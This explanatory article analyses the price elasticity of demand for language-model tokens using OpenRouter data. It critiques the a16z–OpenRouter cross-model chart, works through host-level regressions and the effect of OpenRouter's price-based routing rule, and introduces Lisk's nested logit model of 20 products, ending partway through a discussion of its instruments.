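# Price elasticity of demand for LLM tokens: the evidence from OpenRouter

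## What OpenRouter records and what price elasticity means

Large language models (LLMs) such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek read and write text in tokens, which are roughly word fragments, and companies that sell access to the models usually charge by the token. The price elasticity of demand for tokens is the percentage change in token use when the price rises by 1 percent. Falling prices increase revenue and may call for more data centres if use responds strongly to price, but they reduce revenue if the response is weak. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, wrote that a standard claim about AI is that collapsing token prices increase use enough to raise revenue, and added that this claim had been under pressure for most of 2026.

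Estimating price elasticity requires data on both prices and quantities, but most sellers of tokens publish only their prices. Economists have turned to OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, because it publishes both.

### How OpenRouter works

The company that trains a model is its author, and a company that runs the model on its machines and sells access is a host. A closed model such as GPT-5 has few hosts, because only the author and its licensed partners can serve it. An open-weight model may have many, because anyone can download its trained parameters. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 90 hosts on OpenRouter by December 2025, and more than 20 of them served some of the same open-weight models.

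To use OpenRouter, a developer buys credits and receives a key, a code that identifies the account. The developer's program then sends OpenRouter a request containing some text and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the request to a host of that model, the host returns the generated text, and OpenRouter deducts the charge from the credits. Developers can insist on a particular host or list fallback models. If they do neither, OpenRouter picks the host and favors cheap ones, which complicates any estimate comparing hosts.

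OpenRouter passes the hosts' token prices through unchanged and earns its money from a percentage fee, which in late 2025 was 5.5 percent on purchases of credits. Developers could also use a key from their own account with a provider such as OpenAI. The provider then billed them for the tokens, and OpenRouter charged 5 percent of what the call would have cost on its own platform. A flat percentage fee does little harm to an elasticity estimate because it scales every price equally and so doesn't alter percentage changes. Nagle and Yue (2025) argue in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter has a business reason to keep its price list accurate, which other collections of LLM prices may lack.

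### What the public pages show

OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* page orders models by the tokens they processed in the past day, week or month. In the week ending in early December 2026, the version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017 led with 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with 9.82 trillion. The page also covers market share, the split between open-weight and closed models, cost per session and the applications that use the most tokens.

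Each model also has its own page, which shows each host's input and output prices, speed and reliability, and the model's daily use over the past 90 days. Demirer and colleagues collected these pages by automated download and from the Internet Archive. This gave them an unbroken daily record of token use from January 2025, and prices and use by host from April 2025. They could also see the 20 largest users of each model, usually applications, but not what any ordinary customer bought.

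The use categories (programming, roleplay, translation and so on) come from a much smaller share of traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and of its investor Andreessen Horowitz, reports that an automatic classifier labels about 0.25 percent of prompts and responses, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The labeled sample includes only customers who agree to share data in return for a discount, which Demirer and colleagues put at 1 percent. Aubakirova and colleagues had records of individual requests that outsiders lack, including the time, model, host and token count of each, but not the text of prompts or responses.

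### Elasticity and the level at which it applies

Write Q for the quantity of tokens used and P for the price. The elasticity is

ε = d log Q / d log P

For small changes, elasticity is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. Token prices often move by half or more, and changes that large require logarithms. If the elasticity is the same at every price, demand follows Q = A × P^ε, where Q is use, P is price, ε is the elasticity and A is a constant that sets the scale of demand. If ε is −0.5 and the price halves, use is multiplied by 0.5^(−0.5) = 1.41, a rise of about 41 percent. (The small-change formula would give 25 percent.) Spending is price times use, so it is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71, a fall of about 29 percent. With an elasticity of −1, the same price cut would double use and leave spending unchanged. With −1.5, use would rise 2.8-fold and spending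 would rise by 41 percent.

Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and minus 1, and elastic when it is below minus 1. Some sources drop the minus sign, so their "above one" means below minus 1.

An elasticity is hard to interpret without knowing whose price and whose sales were used to calculate it. With OpenRouter, the sales could be one host's sales of one model, that model's sales across all its hosts, all sales on the platform, or sales in the whole token market. The response to price gets smaller at each broader level, because some of the sales a seller gains from a price cut are taken from rivals, and the broader measures include those rivals' losses.

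In a hypothetical example, two hosts serve the same model, and each processes 100 billion tokens a day. If only host A cuts its price by 10 percent, it gains 12 billion tokens a day, of which 9 billion come from host B and 3 billion are new to the model. Host A's elasticity is about minus 1.2. If both hosts cut their prices by 10 percent, each gains 12 billion tokens and loses 9 billion to the other, so the model's total rises by 6 billion on 200 billion, or 3 percent. The model's elasticity is about minus 0.3, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

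The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in use of one product when the price of another rises by 1 percent. When all prices in a group rise by 1 percent, the percentage change in use of each product is its own-price elasticity plus the sum of its cross-price elasticities with the others in the group. In the example, that is −1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3. Cross-price elasticities between substitutes are positive, so this total is always closer to zero than the own-price elasticity.

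A platform-wide figure also subtracts the share of the model's 6 billion extra tokens that would otherwise have gone to other models on OpenRouter. It reflects only the choice between OpenRouter and the outside option, which is everything else a user could do, including buying directly from a model's author or using no model at all. A market-level figure subtracts the direct purchases too. Demirer and colleagues say this is why their own estimates, made between hosts and between models, must be larger than the aggregate elasticity.

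Price elasticity measured on OpenRouter may be closer to that of the whole market than it seems. OpenRouter passes on the hosts' own prices, so when DeepSeek cuts its price, its direct customers normally get the cut too and have no new reason to move to OpenRouter. A cut in OpenRouter's own fee, however, would draw customers away from buying direct, because it would make the platform cheaper by comparison.

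### The Jevons condition

The Jevons paradox takes its name from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal. For tokens, let D(P) be the quantity that users demand at price P. Total spending is

S(P) = P × D(P)

and its slope with respect to price is

dS/dP = D(P) + P × D′(P) = D(P) × (1 + ε)

because ε equals P × D′(P) / D(P). Demand is positive, so the sign depends on 1 + ε alone. If ε is beyond minus 1, the bracket is negative and a lower price means higher spending. If ε lies between 0 and minus 1, a lower price means lower spending.

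Demirer and colleagues link spending to resource use by assuming that hosts are competitive and charge a price equal to the constant cost of producing a token. Spending then equals the total cost of the resources used, and the condition for more efficient models to raise resource use is again a market-level elasticity more negative than minus 1. Their introduction describes the paradox more loosely, as falling prices causing total quantity to increase. Any product whose sales rise when it gets cheaper would fit that description, so the stricter version in their theory section is the one worth testing.

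The assumption that price equals cost matters because a host can also lower its price by accepting a thinner margin. Each token of a given model then needs as much computing as before, so any rise in use raises the total computing required, even if demand responds only weakly. Spending data can show whether cheaper tokens bring in more revenue, but they can indicate changes in chip and electricity use only where the price fell because each token took fewer resources to produce.

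### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

Most token use does not go through OpenRouter. Companies buy directly from model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic or sign contracts with cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure, and some run open-weight models on their own machines. Consumers and many office workers use models through subscriptions, which have no direct equivalent of a per-token price and under which an extra token usually costs the user nothing.

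Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter had just under 1 percent of the market for LLM inference, the running of trained models, in 2025. Their dollar figures imply a smaller share. They estimate potential savings on the platform of $104 million to $146 million for the year and equate these with 57 to 80 percent of its revenue. Its revenue would then be about $183 million, which is about half a percent of $35.1 billion, the smallest of their three estimates of the whole market.

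OpenRouter looks larger when compared by token count, but it is still small. According to Demirer and colleagues, Azure's AI service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, a total that OpenRouter needed most of the year to pass. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) reported that OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day by the end of November 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's entire API, the interface through which developers' programs call its models.

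OpenRouter's volume has since grown to 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, or about 25 trillion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That monthly total is nearly 25 times January's. The estimate that OpenRouter has 1 percent of the market dates from 2025 and may no longer hold, depending on how fast the rest of the market grew. In late November 2026, Kedrosky still called OpenRouter "merely a slice of the market", though a very large one and useful for judging direction.

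### Who the users are

OpenRouter's core customers are developers who build applications on models, and Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young and startup-oriented. In late 2025, programming accounted for nearly half of the tokens, and roleplay and technology for roughly 15 percent each. Aubakirova and colleagues used billing addresses to estimate that more than half of use came from outside the United States.

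These people chose a service whose selling point is that changing models is easy. Nagle and Yue infer that they are more willing to experiment than the average buyer, and that firms with strict security needs are underrepresented because they contract directly with model authors. Azure's records partly support this. In any given month, over half of the firms on Azure used only one model, and most of the rest sent more than 90 percent of their use to one model. However, Azure offered fewer models, which may explain some of this concentration. If the inference is right, OpenRouter data will tend to overstate how readily buyers in general switch models when prices change. We can learn much less from it about whether OpenRouter's users would buy more or fewer tokens in total.

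EconoTimes reported that keys OpenRouter labels agentic, which belong to programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, produced 76 percent of tokens in October 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier. An elasticity estimated from 2025 data therefore describes a rather different population from the one now on the platform.

Some of the traffic goes to free models. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia offers free, ranked ninth in early December 2026 with 4.56 trillion tokens in a week. The elasticity formula uses the logarithm of price, which is undefined at zero, so it cannot include free models, even though they may take business from paid ones. Demirer and colleagues drop free requests where they can and acknowledge that some measurement error remains. Model developers also test unreleased models on OpenRouter under false names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, was available free for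 a time as "Optimus Alpha".

Developers who bring their own keys pay the host under their own contract, so a negotiated discount would not appear in OpenRouter's price list. OpenRouter's figures on paid use in 2026 exclude these developers and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), also exclude free models, internal accounts and reseller traffic. The figures therefore match tokens to dollars more closely, but they cover a smaller group than the public rankings do.

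### List price, effective price and the changing token

A model has several list prices. Hosts charge more for output than for input (the median ratio on OpenRouter was 3 to 1 in 2025), and they give deep discounts on cached text, which is input the host has recently processed and can reuse. The effective price is the average users pay per million tokens across all these rates. It can change even when list prices don't, for instance when users send longer prompts or switch to a cheaper model. It can also hold steady while models of a given quality get cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that the average input price, weighted by use and before cache discounts, stayed near $1 per million tokens through 2025. Over two years, the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level had fallen about a thousandfold, but users had moved to better models.

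OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 at twice the list price of GPT-5.4, raising input from $2.50 to $5 per million tokens and output from $15 to $30. OpenRouter used the launch to measure the gap between list and effective price. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) compares what users who switched their main model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 paid per million tokens over three days before the launch and four days after it. Their costs rose by 49 to 92 percent.

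| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median output length | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.4 | Cost per million tokens, GPT-5.5 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | $4.89 | $9.37 | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | $2.25 | $3.81 | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | $1.42 | $2.15 | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | $1.02 | $1.65 | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | $0.74 | $1.10 | +49% |
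| Over 128,000 | −34% | $0.71 | $1.31 | +85% |

The newer model's shorter answers to long prompts, which Summerville credits with softening the increase, can be only part of the explanation. Output shrank most for the longest prompts, where costs still rose by 85 percent, and grew by half for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, where costs rose less. For a prompt of 80,000 tokens, an answer of median length made up only about 5 percent of the GPT-5.4 bill. A few very long answers could raise that share, but a change in how much text came from the cache is at least as plausible a cause. The post gives no cache figures for the two models.

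An elasticity estimate depends a good deal on which price is used. If token use had fallen by 20 percent after the launch, the elasticity would be minus 0.32 based on the doubled list price, but minus 0.56 based on the 49 percent increase in the effective price.

Quantity is also hard to measure, because developers can change how their models split text into tokens. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7 without changing the list price. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that the new model counted 32 to 45 percent more tokens than its predecessor for equivalent prompt text. Users who switched paid 12 to 27 percent more on prompts above 2,000 tokens. Caching limited the increase in cost, since cached tokens were discounted by 90 percent and, in the longest prompts, 93 percent of the extra tokens were cached. Anthropic's own token counts would therefore have shown usage rising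 at a constant list price even if users did no additional work.

OpenRouter avoids this problem by keeping a second count that treats every four ordinary characters as one token, whatever the model. Both of Summerville's cost comparisons use this count. It makes amounts of text comparable across models, but EconoTimes points out that different models can need different amounts of hardware to process the same number of tokens.

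## The a16z–OpenRouter study: price and use compared across models

*State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), reports in its cost analysis that token use hardly responds to price. Aubakirova and colleagues had metadata on billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, and their price analysis covered 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They plotted each model as a point, with its effective price per million tokens on one axis and its total use on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of a line through the points has the same form as an elasticity.

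The line is nearly flat. Aubakirova and colleagues estimate from it that a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about minus 0.05 to minus 0.07, and they call demand "relatively price-inelastic". They give no margin of error. If this were the true elasticity for the whole market, halving token prices would raise use by about 4 percent and cut spending by nearly half.

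### Four groups of models

Aubakirova and colleagues sort the models into four groups and give two examples of each. The table shows their figures for price and use. Use is given as a base-10 logarithm, so one extra point means ten times as many tokens. The last column shows each model's use as a percentage of that of the most heavily used model in the table.

| Group | Model | Price per million tokens | Use (log) | Use relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
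|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient giants | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.147 | 6.68 | 65% |
| Efficient giants | DeepSeek V3 0324 | $0.394 | 6.55 | 48% |
| Premium leaders | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.963 | 6.87 | 100% |
| Premium leaders | Claude Sonnet 4 | $1.937 | 6.84 | 93% |
| Long tail | Qwen 2 7B Instruct | $0.052 | 2.91 | 0.011% |
| Long tail | Granite 4.0 Micro | $0.036 | 2.95 | 0.012% |
| Premium specialists | GPT-4 | $34.068 | 3.53 | 0.046% |
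| Premium specialists | GPT-5 Pro | $34.965 | 3.42 | 0.035% |

GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive model in the table, costs almost a thousand times as much as Granite 4.0 Micro, the cheapest. The study's trend line predicts that the cheapest model will have about 1.4 to 1.6 times the use of the most expensive. Actual use in the table varies by a factor of about 9,000, and the little-used models are at both ends of the price range.

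A straight line fitted to these eight models has a slope of almost exactly zero, even though use is low among the cheapest models, high in the middle and low again among the most expensive. The rise and the fall cancel out in the fit. The eight models are hand-picked, so the full chart may have a different shape, but they show that a flat line doesn't necessarily mean use is similar at every price.

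### Why the slope is not an elasticity

An elasticity measures the effect of price alone, but models differ in almost everything else too, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if one company changed its price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash and had 55 percent more use, which gives a slope of about 0.17. If that were an elasticity, Google could gain customers by raising its price. The slope is about -2.7 from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 Pro, and about 8 from Qwen 2 7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

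Developers prefer better models, and their makers charge more for them, so high prices and heavy use often go together even if every user would use a model less if its price rose. Demirer and colleagues describe this effect of quality as the main difficulty in estimating demand for tokens. Across 152 models, they found that each additional point on the Intelligence Index, a combined score on eight benchmarks, went with a price about 3.9 percent higher.

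Comparing price and use across models can badly mislead, as an example with two invented models shows. Suppose that users don't switch between the models and that demand for each is Q = A × P^(−1), where Q is in billions of tokens a day and P is in dollars per million tokens. The true elasticity is then −1. The basic model costs $0.20 and has an A of 2, so its use is 2 / 0.20 = 10 billion tokens a day. The better model costs $2, but users would want ten times as much of it at any given price, so its A is 20 and its use is 20 / 2 = 10 billion. The line between the two models is flat, which suggests an elasticity of zero, yet halving the better model's price to $1 would double its use to 20 billion.

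With many models and a common elasticity ε, the slope of the fitted line is

slope = ε + Cov(log A, log P) / Var(log P)

where A now stands for everything other than price that makes users want a model. The added term measures how quickly a model's appeal rises with its price. To turn a true elasticity of minus 1 into a slope of minus 0.06, it has to be 0.94, which means that a model costing 10 percent more would attract about 9 percent more use if prices were equal. A true elasticity of minus 2 would need a term of 1.94. The chart fits either case, because it has no separate measure of appeal.

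Controlling for a benchmark score would help only a little. The Intelligence Index on its own accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in price, and users may also care about reliability, privacy or how well a model works with their software. Demirer and colleagues instead compare hosts selling the same model, which roughly doubles their estimate of how strongly use responds to price.

The chart also gives every model equal weight. The four least-used models in the table account for about 0.03 percent of the eight models' tokens but make up half the points on the chart. Weighting the eight by tokens changes the slope from zero to about plus 0.2, though neither slope is an elasticity.

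The chart also doesn't show how users reacted to price changes. Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed models on OpenRouter generally stayed the same after launch, and that new closed models tended to start at their predecessors' prices. Prices of open-weight models did change, but the chart gives only one average for each model, so it doesn't show how use changed afterwards. Total use also depends on how long a model has been on sale, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that GPT-5 Pro was a recent release.

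Effective prices are also a problem because they partly depend on how people use a model. The two Claude models in the table had the same list prices, but their effective prices differ slightly, presumably because users sent them different mixes of input, output and cached text. Aubakirova and colleagues also point out that high-frequency workloads benefit more from caching, so heavy use can lower a model's effective price. This pushes the slope down, while quality pushes it up. Because of these opposing effects, the chart alone can't prove that the true response is stronger than minus 0.06, though it probably is.

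Companies' pricing also gives reason to doubt that minus 0.06 is the elasticity of a typical closed model. At that elasticity, a company could double its price, lose about 4 percent of its tokens and collect nearly twice the revenue, while spending less on computing. Some companies may keep prices low to win customers for later, but it would be strange for so many to forgo that much revenue if customers were so indifferent to price.

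### What different uses cost

Aubakirova and colleagues made a similar chart for categories of use, such as programming and translation, and divided it at the median cost of $0.73 per million tokens. The category labels are available only from May 2025.

Programming had the highest volume, at roughly the median cost, and roleplay had nearly as much volume at a low cost. Technology was by far the most expensive category but was still heavily used, while science was near the dividing line. Finance, academia, health and marketing had above-median costs and lower volumes. Translation, legal work and trivia also had low volumes but were cheap.

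Aubakirova and colleagues take the expensive categories as signs that users will pay more where accuracy or expertise matters. That may be right, but OpenRouter and the hosts don't set prices by category, so translators and programmers see the same price list. Translators' average cost is lower largely because they choose cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues found that in the 30 days to 6 December 2025, translation users paid an average input price of $0.17 per million tokens and chose models with an average intelligence score of 0.32. Programming had the highest average score, 0.51, and search engine optimization had an average input price of $1.40.

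The category chart therefore shows which models people choose for which work, but not how much more translation they would do if the models they use for it became cheaper. The volume of programming also depends partly on how many programmers use OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues leave open whether technology questions cost so much because users value the answers highly or because the questions need models that are expensive to run.

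### Claims about inelastic demand and the Jevons paradox

Aubakirova and colleagues begin their cost analysis by mentioning similarities to the Jevons paradox, but say that they "do not attempt to formally analyze the paradox or causality". Later in the analysis, they conclude that demand is inelastic at a macro level and that there is "some evidence of Jevons Paradox". They argue that as models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 became cheaper, people built them into more products and total consumption rose sharply.

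Those two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The paradox requires a market-level elasticity more negative than minus 1. If minus 0.06 were a sound estimate of the elasticity for individual models, the market-level figure would be even closer to zero, which would rule out the paradox. Aubakirova and colleagues may mean only that particular cheap models gained a lot of use, but that could happen whether market-level demand responds strongly or weakly to price. Their chart has no time dimension, so it can't show use rising as prices fell, and it doesn't separate new use from use that moved over from other models.

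Some of the study's other conclusions also go beyond its data. It cites GPT-4 as an expensive model with heavy use, though it has just said that people use GPT-4 sparingly, and its table shows GPT-4 with less than a two-thousandth of the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It attributes the success of Claude Sonnet 4 to enterprise customers who care little about price. But the chart doesn't distinguish enterprises from hobbyists, and the study's limitations section lists enterprise usage as outside the scope of its data.

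a16z's newsletter *Jevons or Bust* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenRouter data. It reported that the price per million tokens had fallen to about a third of its February 2025 level while consumption had grown fivefold. Treating all of that growth as a response to price would give an elasticity of about minus 1.5, though the newsletter doesn't calculate one and concedes that "eye-balling a chart isn't correlation". New models and new customers arrived over the same months, so this comparison is confounded too. Still, the estimate for one platform in roughly one year can be minus 0.06 or minus 1.5, depending on the comparison.

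### Pricing power and what price does explain

In December 2025, the venture capitalist Tunguz quoted the study's statement about weak price elasticity as evidence that the makers of closed models had kept their pricing power, even though open-weight models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. He concluded that closed providers "don't need to compete on price".

Customers' willingness to pay for Claude shows that they see something in it that cheaper models lack. Pricing power also depends on how many of them would leave if Anthropic raised its price, which can't be read from the chart. In the invented example, the better model sells as many tokens as one at a tenth of its price, but raising its price would not increase its maker's revenue.

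OpenRouter and a16z both have commercial interests in the subject. The study's conclusion that developers need several models suits OpenRouter's business. Midha (2025) announced in *Investing in OpenRouter*, about five months before the study he co-wrote, that a16z had led a funding round for the company. Casado (2026) added in *OpenRouter & Stripe* that a16z had made a seed investment too, and that the payments company Stripe had signed a deal to acquire OpenRouter. In its own announcement, OpenRouter (2026) said it remained committed to providing open signals about how people use models. These interests don't all favor the same elasticity. Evidence that demand responds weakly to price would suit sellers of expensive models, while evidence of a Jevons paradox would help to justify spending on data centres.

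The study does support its more modest statement that "price alone explains little about usage". Use differs enormously among models at similar prices, and some models with very different prices are used about equally. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi compares this with what finance researchers call latent demand, which is demand for qualities the researcher can't observe. For a language model, these might include uptime, data retention policies, customer support and its developer's reputation. They could help explain why open-weight models account for a minority of OpenRouter's tokens despite their low prices.

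But price can have a strong effect on use even if it explains little of the variation between models. If quality and reputation make one model's use thousands of times another's, a price cut that doubles a model's use will barely show in a chart of all models.

Aubakirova and colleagues expect elasticity to rise as models converge in quality, which is plausible because customers switch more readily between similar products. But the line in their chart could also become steeper without any user becoming more sensitive to price. Differences in quality obscure part of the response to price, so as those differences shrink, the line's slope would move closer to the true elasticity.

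## Estimates from price differences between hosts and over time

Hosts of an open-weight model sell the same product at different prices, so comparing hosts avoids the quality differences that confound comparisons between models. Demirer and colleagues used these price differences to estimate how a host's sales respond to its price. They excluded closed models because each has few hosts, and nearly all of them charge the same price, typically under contracts with the model's developer.

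### The regression

Each observation is one host's sales of one model on one day, and there are 32,539 of them. The equation is

log Q_imt = β₁ log P_imt + β₂ log S_imt + β₃ log L_imt + β₄ log C_imt + γ_tm + δ_im + ε_imt

where i is the host, m the model and t the day. Q is the number of tokens processed and P is the input price. S is speed in tokens per second, L is the delay before the first token arrives, and C is the context length, the most text the host lets the model handle at once. The terms γ and δ are fixed effects, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Price and quantity are both in logarithms, so β₁ has the form of an elasticity.

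Demirer and colleagues ran the regression with three sets of fixed effects. The table adds 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Fixed effects | Price coefficient β₁ | Standard error | 95 percent interval | What the effects remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.55 | 0.09 | −0.73 to −0.37 | Changes common to the whole platform, such as its growth |
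| Day; model | −1.08 | 0.19 | −1.45 to −0.71 | Also lasting differences between models, such as quality |
| Day-by-model; host-by-model | −1.11 | 0.22 | −1.54 to −0.68 | Also daily swings in a model's popularity and lasting differences between its hosts |

The first version still compares models of different quality. The second removes those differences, and the estimate nearly doubles. The third allows for a model's cheaper hosts also being better in ways the data don't record. The estimate hardly changes, so lasting differences of that kind probably didn't distort the second version much.

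In the third version, the host-by-model effects absorb any price that never changes, so a host with a constant price serves only as a comparison for hosts that changed theirs. Price changes are fairly common for open-weight models, occurring in 5.5 percent of the weeks in which a host offered a model, compared with 1.8 percent for closed models.

The estimate may understate how strongly demand responds to price, for two reasons. OpenRouter publishes token counts only for a model's ten largest hosts, so if a host raises its price and drops out of the ten, its lost usage isn't recorded. Hosts may also cut prices when demand is low and raise them when it is high. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully eliminate this feedback. They see signs of it in the coefficient on speed, which is slightly negative, presumably because heavy use slows a host down. Leaving out speed, delay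 and context length gives very similar price estimates.

### From one host to the whole market

Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely, because the market-level elasticity must be closer to zero than the host-level elasticity, which is slightly beyond minus 1.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the regression supports only part of it. The interval reaches minus 1.54, so the market-level figure could itself be beyond minus 1 if hosts took none of their extra sales from each other. That is improbable, since the hosts sell identical models through the same interface and much of the extra business is likely to come from rivals. The regression can't measure how much, because the day-by-model effects absorb every change in a model's total use. If all of a model's hosts halved their prices on the same day and its use doubled, the estimate would not reflect the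 increase.

The coefficient also combines the host's own gains with its rivals' losses. In the earlier example of two hosts, a 10 percent price cut raised host A's sales by 12 percent and lowered host B's by 9 percent. This regression would use the gap of 21 percentage points and give an estimate of about minus 2.1, although A's own elasticity was minus 1.2 and the model's was minus 0.3. The estimate is closer to the host's own elasticity when a model has many hosts.

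In his commentary on the paper, whoisnnamdi concludes that price competition is zero-sum, because an elasticity of minus 1 leaves a host's revenue unchanged when it cuts its price. At minus 1.11, a 10 percent cut raises revenue by about 1 percent. Across the interval, the change in revenue ranges from a 3 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, and the host has to process more tokens in every case.

That is hard to reconcile with hosts competing on price. A host that faced an elasticity of minus 1.11 would maximize its profit by charging about ten times what a token cost it to produce. Yet OpenRouter, in a post reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenRouter Release Notes* (2026), listed "vanishing margins" among the results of its hosts' price competition. Hosts may expect to lose more customers to a high price over several months than they do from day to day, or the estimate may understate how strongly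 customers respond to price.

Demirer and colleagues leave open how demand responds to price in the long run, for a similar reason. A firm may take months to decide whether to use a language model and what to build with it, and it won't revise that decision because one host changes its price. Years of falling prices could still lead to many new uses. They say the rapid growth of OpenRouter and the industry is consistent with this, but growth can have other causes.

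### How much of the response comes from the routing software

Demirer and colleagues note that some of the price sensitivity they found may come from OpenRouter's software rather than users' choices, because the software picks the host for developers who don't name one.

By default, OpenRouter first sets aside hosts that have had significant outages in the last 30 seconds, according to its *Provider Routing* documentation. It then picks at random among the cheapest of the rest, with each host's chance proportional to one divided by the square of its price. A host charging $1 per million tokens is therefore nine times as likely to get a request as one charging $3. A copy of that page from September 2025, within the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, already described a default that prioritized price.

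If the rule governed all traffic, host i's share of a model's tokens would be

s_i = P_i^(−2) / Σ_k P_k^(−2)

where the sum runs over all the model's hosts. For any two hosts i and k, it follows that

log Q_i − log Q_k = −2 × (log P_i − log P_k)

The sum is the same for every host of a model on a given day, so the day-by-model effects absorb it. The regression would return a coefficient of exactly −2 even if no user looked at prices. A host's own elasticity would be −2 × (1 − s_i), or −1.8 for a host with a tenth of the model's tokens and −1 for a host with half.

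The actual estimate is a little over half of minus 2. Some tokens bypass the default rule, because some developers name their host and OpenRouter tries to keep a conversation with the host that has already cached its text. Suppose that several hosts charge about the same, that each gets 56 percent of its tokens through the default rule, and that its other customers ignore price. A small price change would then produce a coefficient of about minus 1.11. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the default rule alone could account for the whole estimate.

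A host setting its prices needn't care whether people or software send it requests. But the difference matters to anyone using the elasticity estimate to judge how much users care about price, or whether cheaper tokens increase total use, since software that moves a request from one host to another creates no new demand.

OpenRouter has since changed the rule twice. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva 2026) explains that in March 2026 OpenRouter began ranking hosts by quality first for requests that let a model call outside tools, though price still affected the order among hosts that ranked similarly. In October it changed the default for other requests. According to the post that Releasebot reproduced, the old default chose hosts almost entirely by input price, the same price that Demirer and colleagues used. About 77 percent of requests went to models with more than one host. The new default also weighs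 speed and reliability, and it raised the cost per request by 6 percent in OpenRouter's experiment.

The same regression on data from late 2026 would probably show a weaker response to price even if users hadn't changed. Comparing estimates from just before and just after the October change would be a good way to measure how much of the response came from the software.

### Lisk's model of 20 products

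Closed models need a different method because each one costs the same at every host. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University's Stern School of Business, uses weekly data on 53 open-weight and closed models from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026.

Only about 0.02 percent of the price variation in Lisk's data occurs within a model over time, which makes it hard to estimate elasticity by following each model's use as its price changes. The share is so small partly because Lisk measures variation in dollars. Prices range from $0.025 to $45 per million tokens, so even a large percentage cut to a cheap model's price adds little to the total. Most models also kept their launch price throughout the period.

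Lisk therefore combined the models into 20 products by grouping each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers. A product's price is the average price of its models, weighted by tokens. With this grouping, about 23 percent of price variation occurs within a product over time. That is enough for estimation, but much of it may not come from changes in the prices of individual models.

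Suppose a product consists of two equally used models, one priced at $1 and the other at $3, so its average price is $2. If use of the cheaper model doubles for a reason unrelated to price, the product's total use rises by 50 percent and its average price falls to $1.67. A simple calculation would give an elasticity of about minus 2.2, although neither model's price has changed.

The demand equation is a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among products that fall into groups. Here the groups are open-weight and closed models:

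ln s_jt − ln s_0t = α ln p_jt + σ ln s_j|g,t + X_jt β + δ_t + ξ_jt

The left side compares product j's share of the market in week t with the share of the outside option. On the right, p is the product's average price and s_j|g is its share of its own group. X contains the product's LM Arena score, whether the product is open-weight, and whether it is the latest release in its series. LM Arena is a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The δ terms are week effects, and ξ is any appeal the data don't capture. The coefficient α measures the effect of price. The groups don't matter if σ is zero, and users switch almost entirely within a group if it is near 1.

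Lisk estimates α at minus 0.211, with a standard error of 0.036, and σ at 0.78. The elasticity of a single product is

ε_j = α × [1/(1 − σ) − σ/(1 − σ) × s_j|g − s_j]

and its average across products, weighted by tokens, is minus 0.78. With these values of α and σ, no product's elasticity can be beyond −0.211/0.22, or about minus 0.96, however small its share.

Lisk's main finding is that users switch more between products in the same group than between groups. Among the ten largest products, the average cross-price elasticity is 0.126 within a group and 0.008 between groups. A 10 percent price rise for one product would thus raise the use of another product in its group by about 1.3 percent, but would raise the use of a product in the other group by only 0.08 percent. Before rounding, the within-group elasticity is 14.9 times the between-group elasticity, with a 95 percent interval from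 about 10 to 49.

Some of that contrast comes from the form of the demand equation. The cross-price elasticity between groups is always −α times the market share of the product whose price changed, so a product with 4 percent of the market has an elasticity of 0.008. The equation can't represent a closed model that competes closely with one particular open-weight model.

### The instruments

Appealing products may have high prices, and a product's average price changes when use shifts within it. Lisk addresses both problems with instruments, which are variables that should be related to a product's price and group share and should affect its use only through them. The four instruments are the number of rival products in the market, the number of rivals in the same group, the total LM Arena score of those group rivals, and the total score of the same author's other products.

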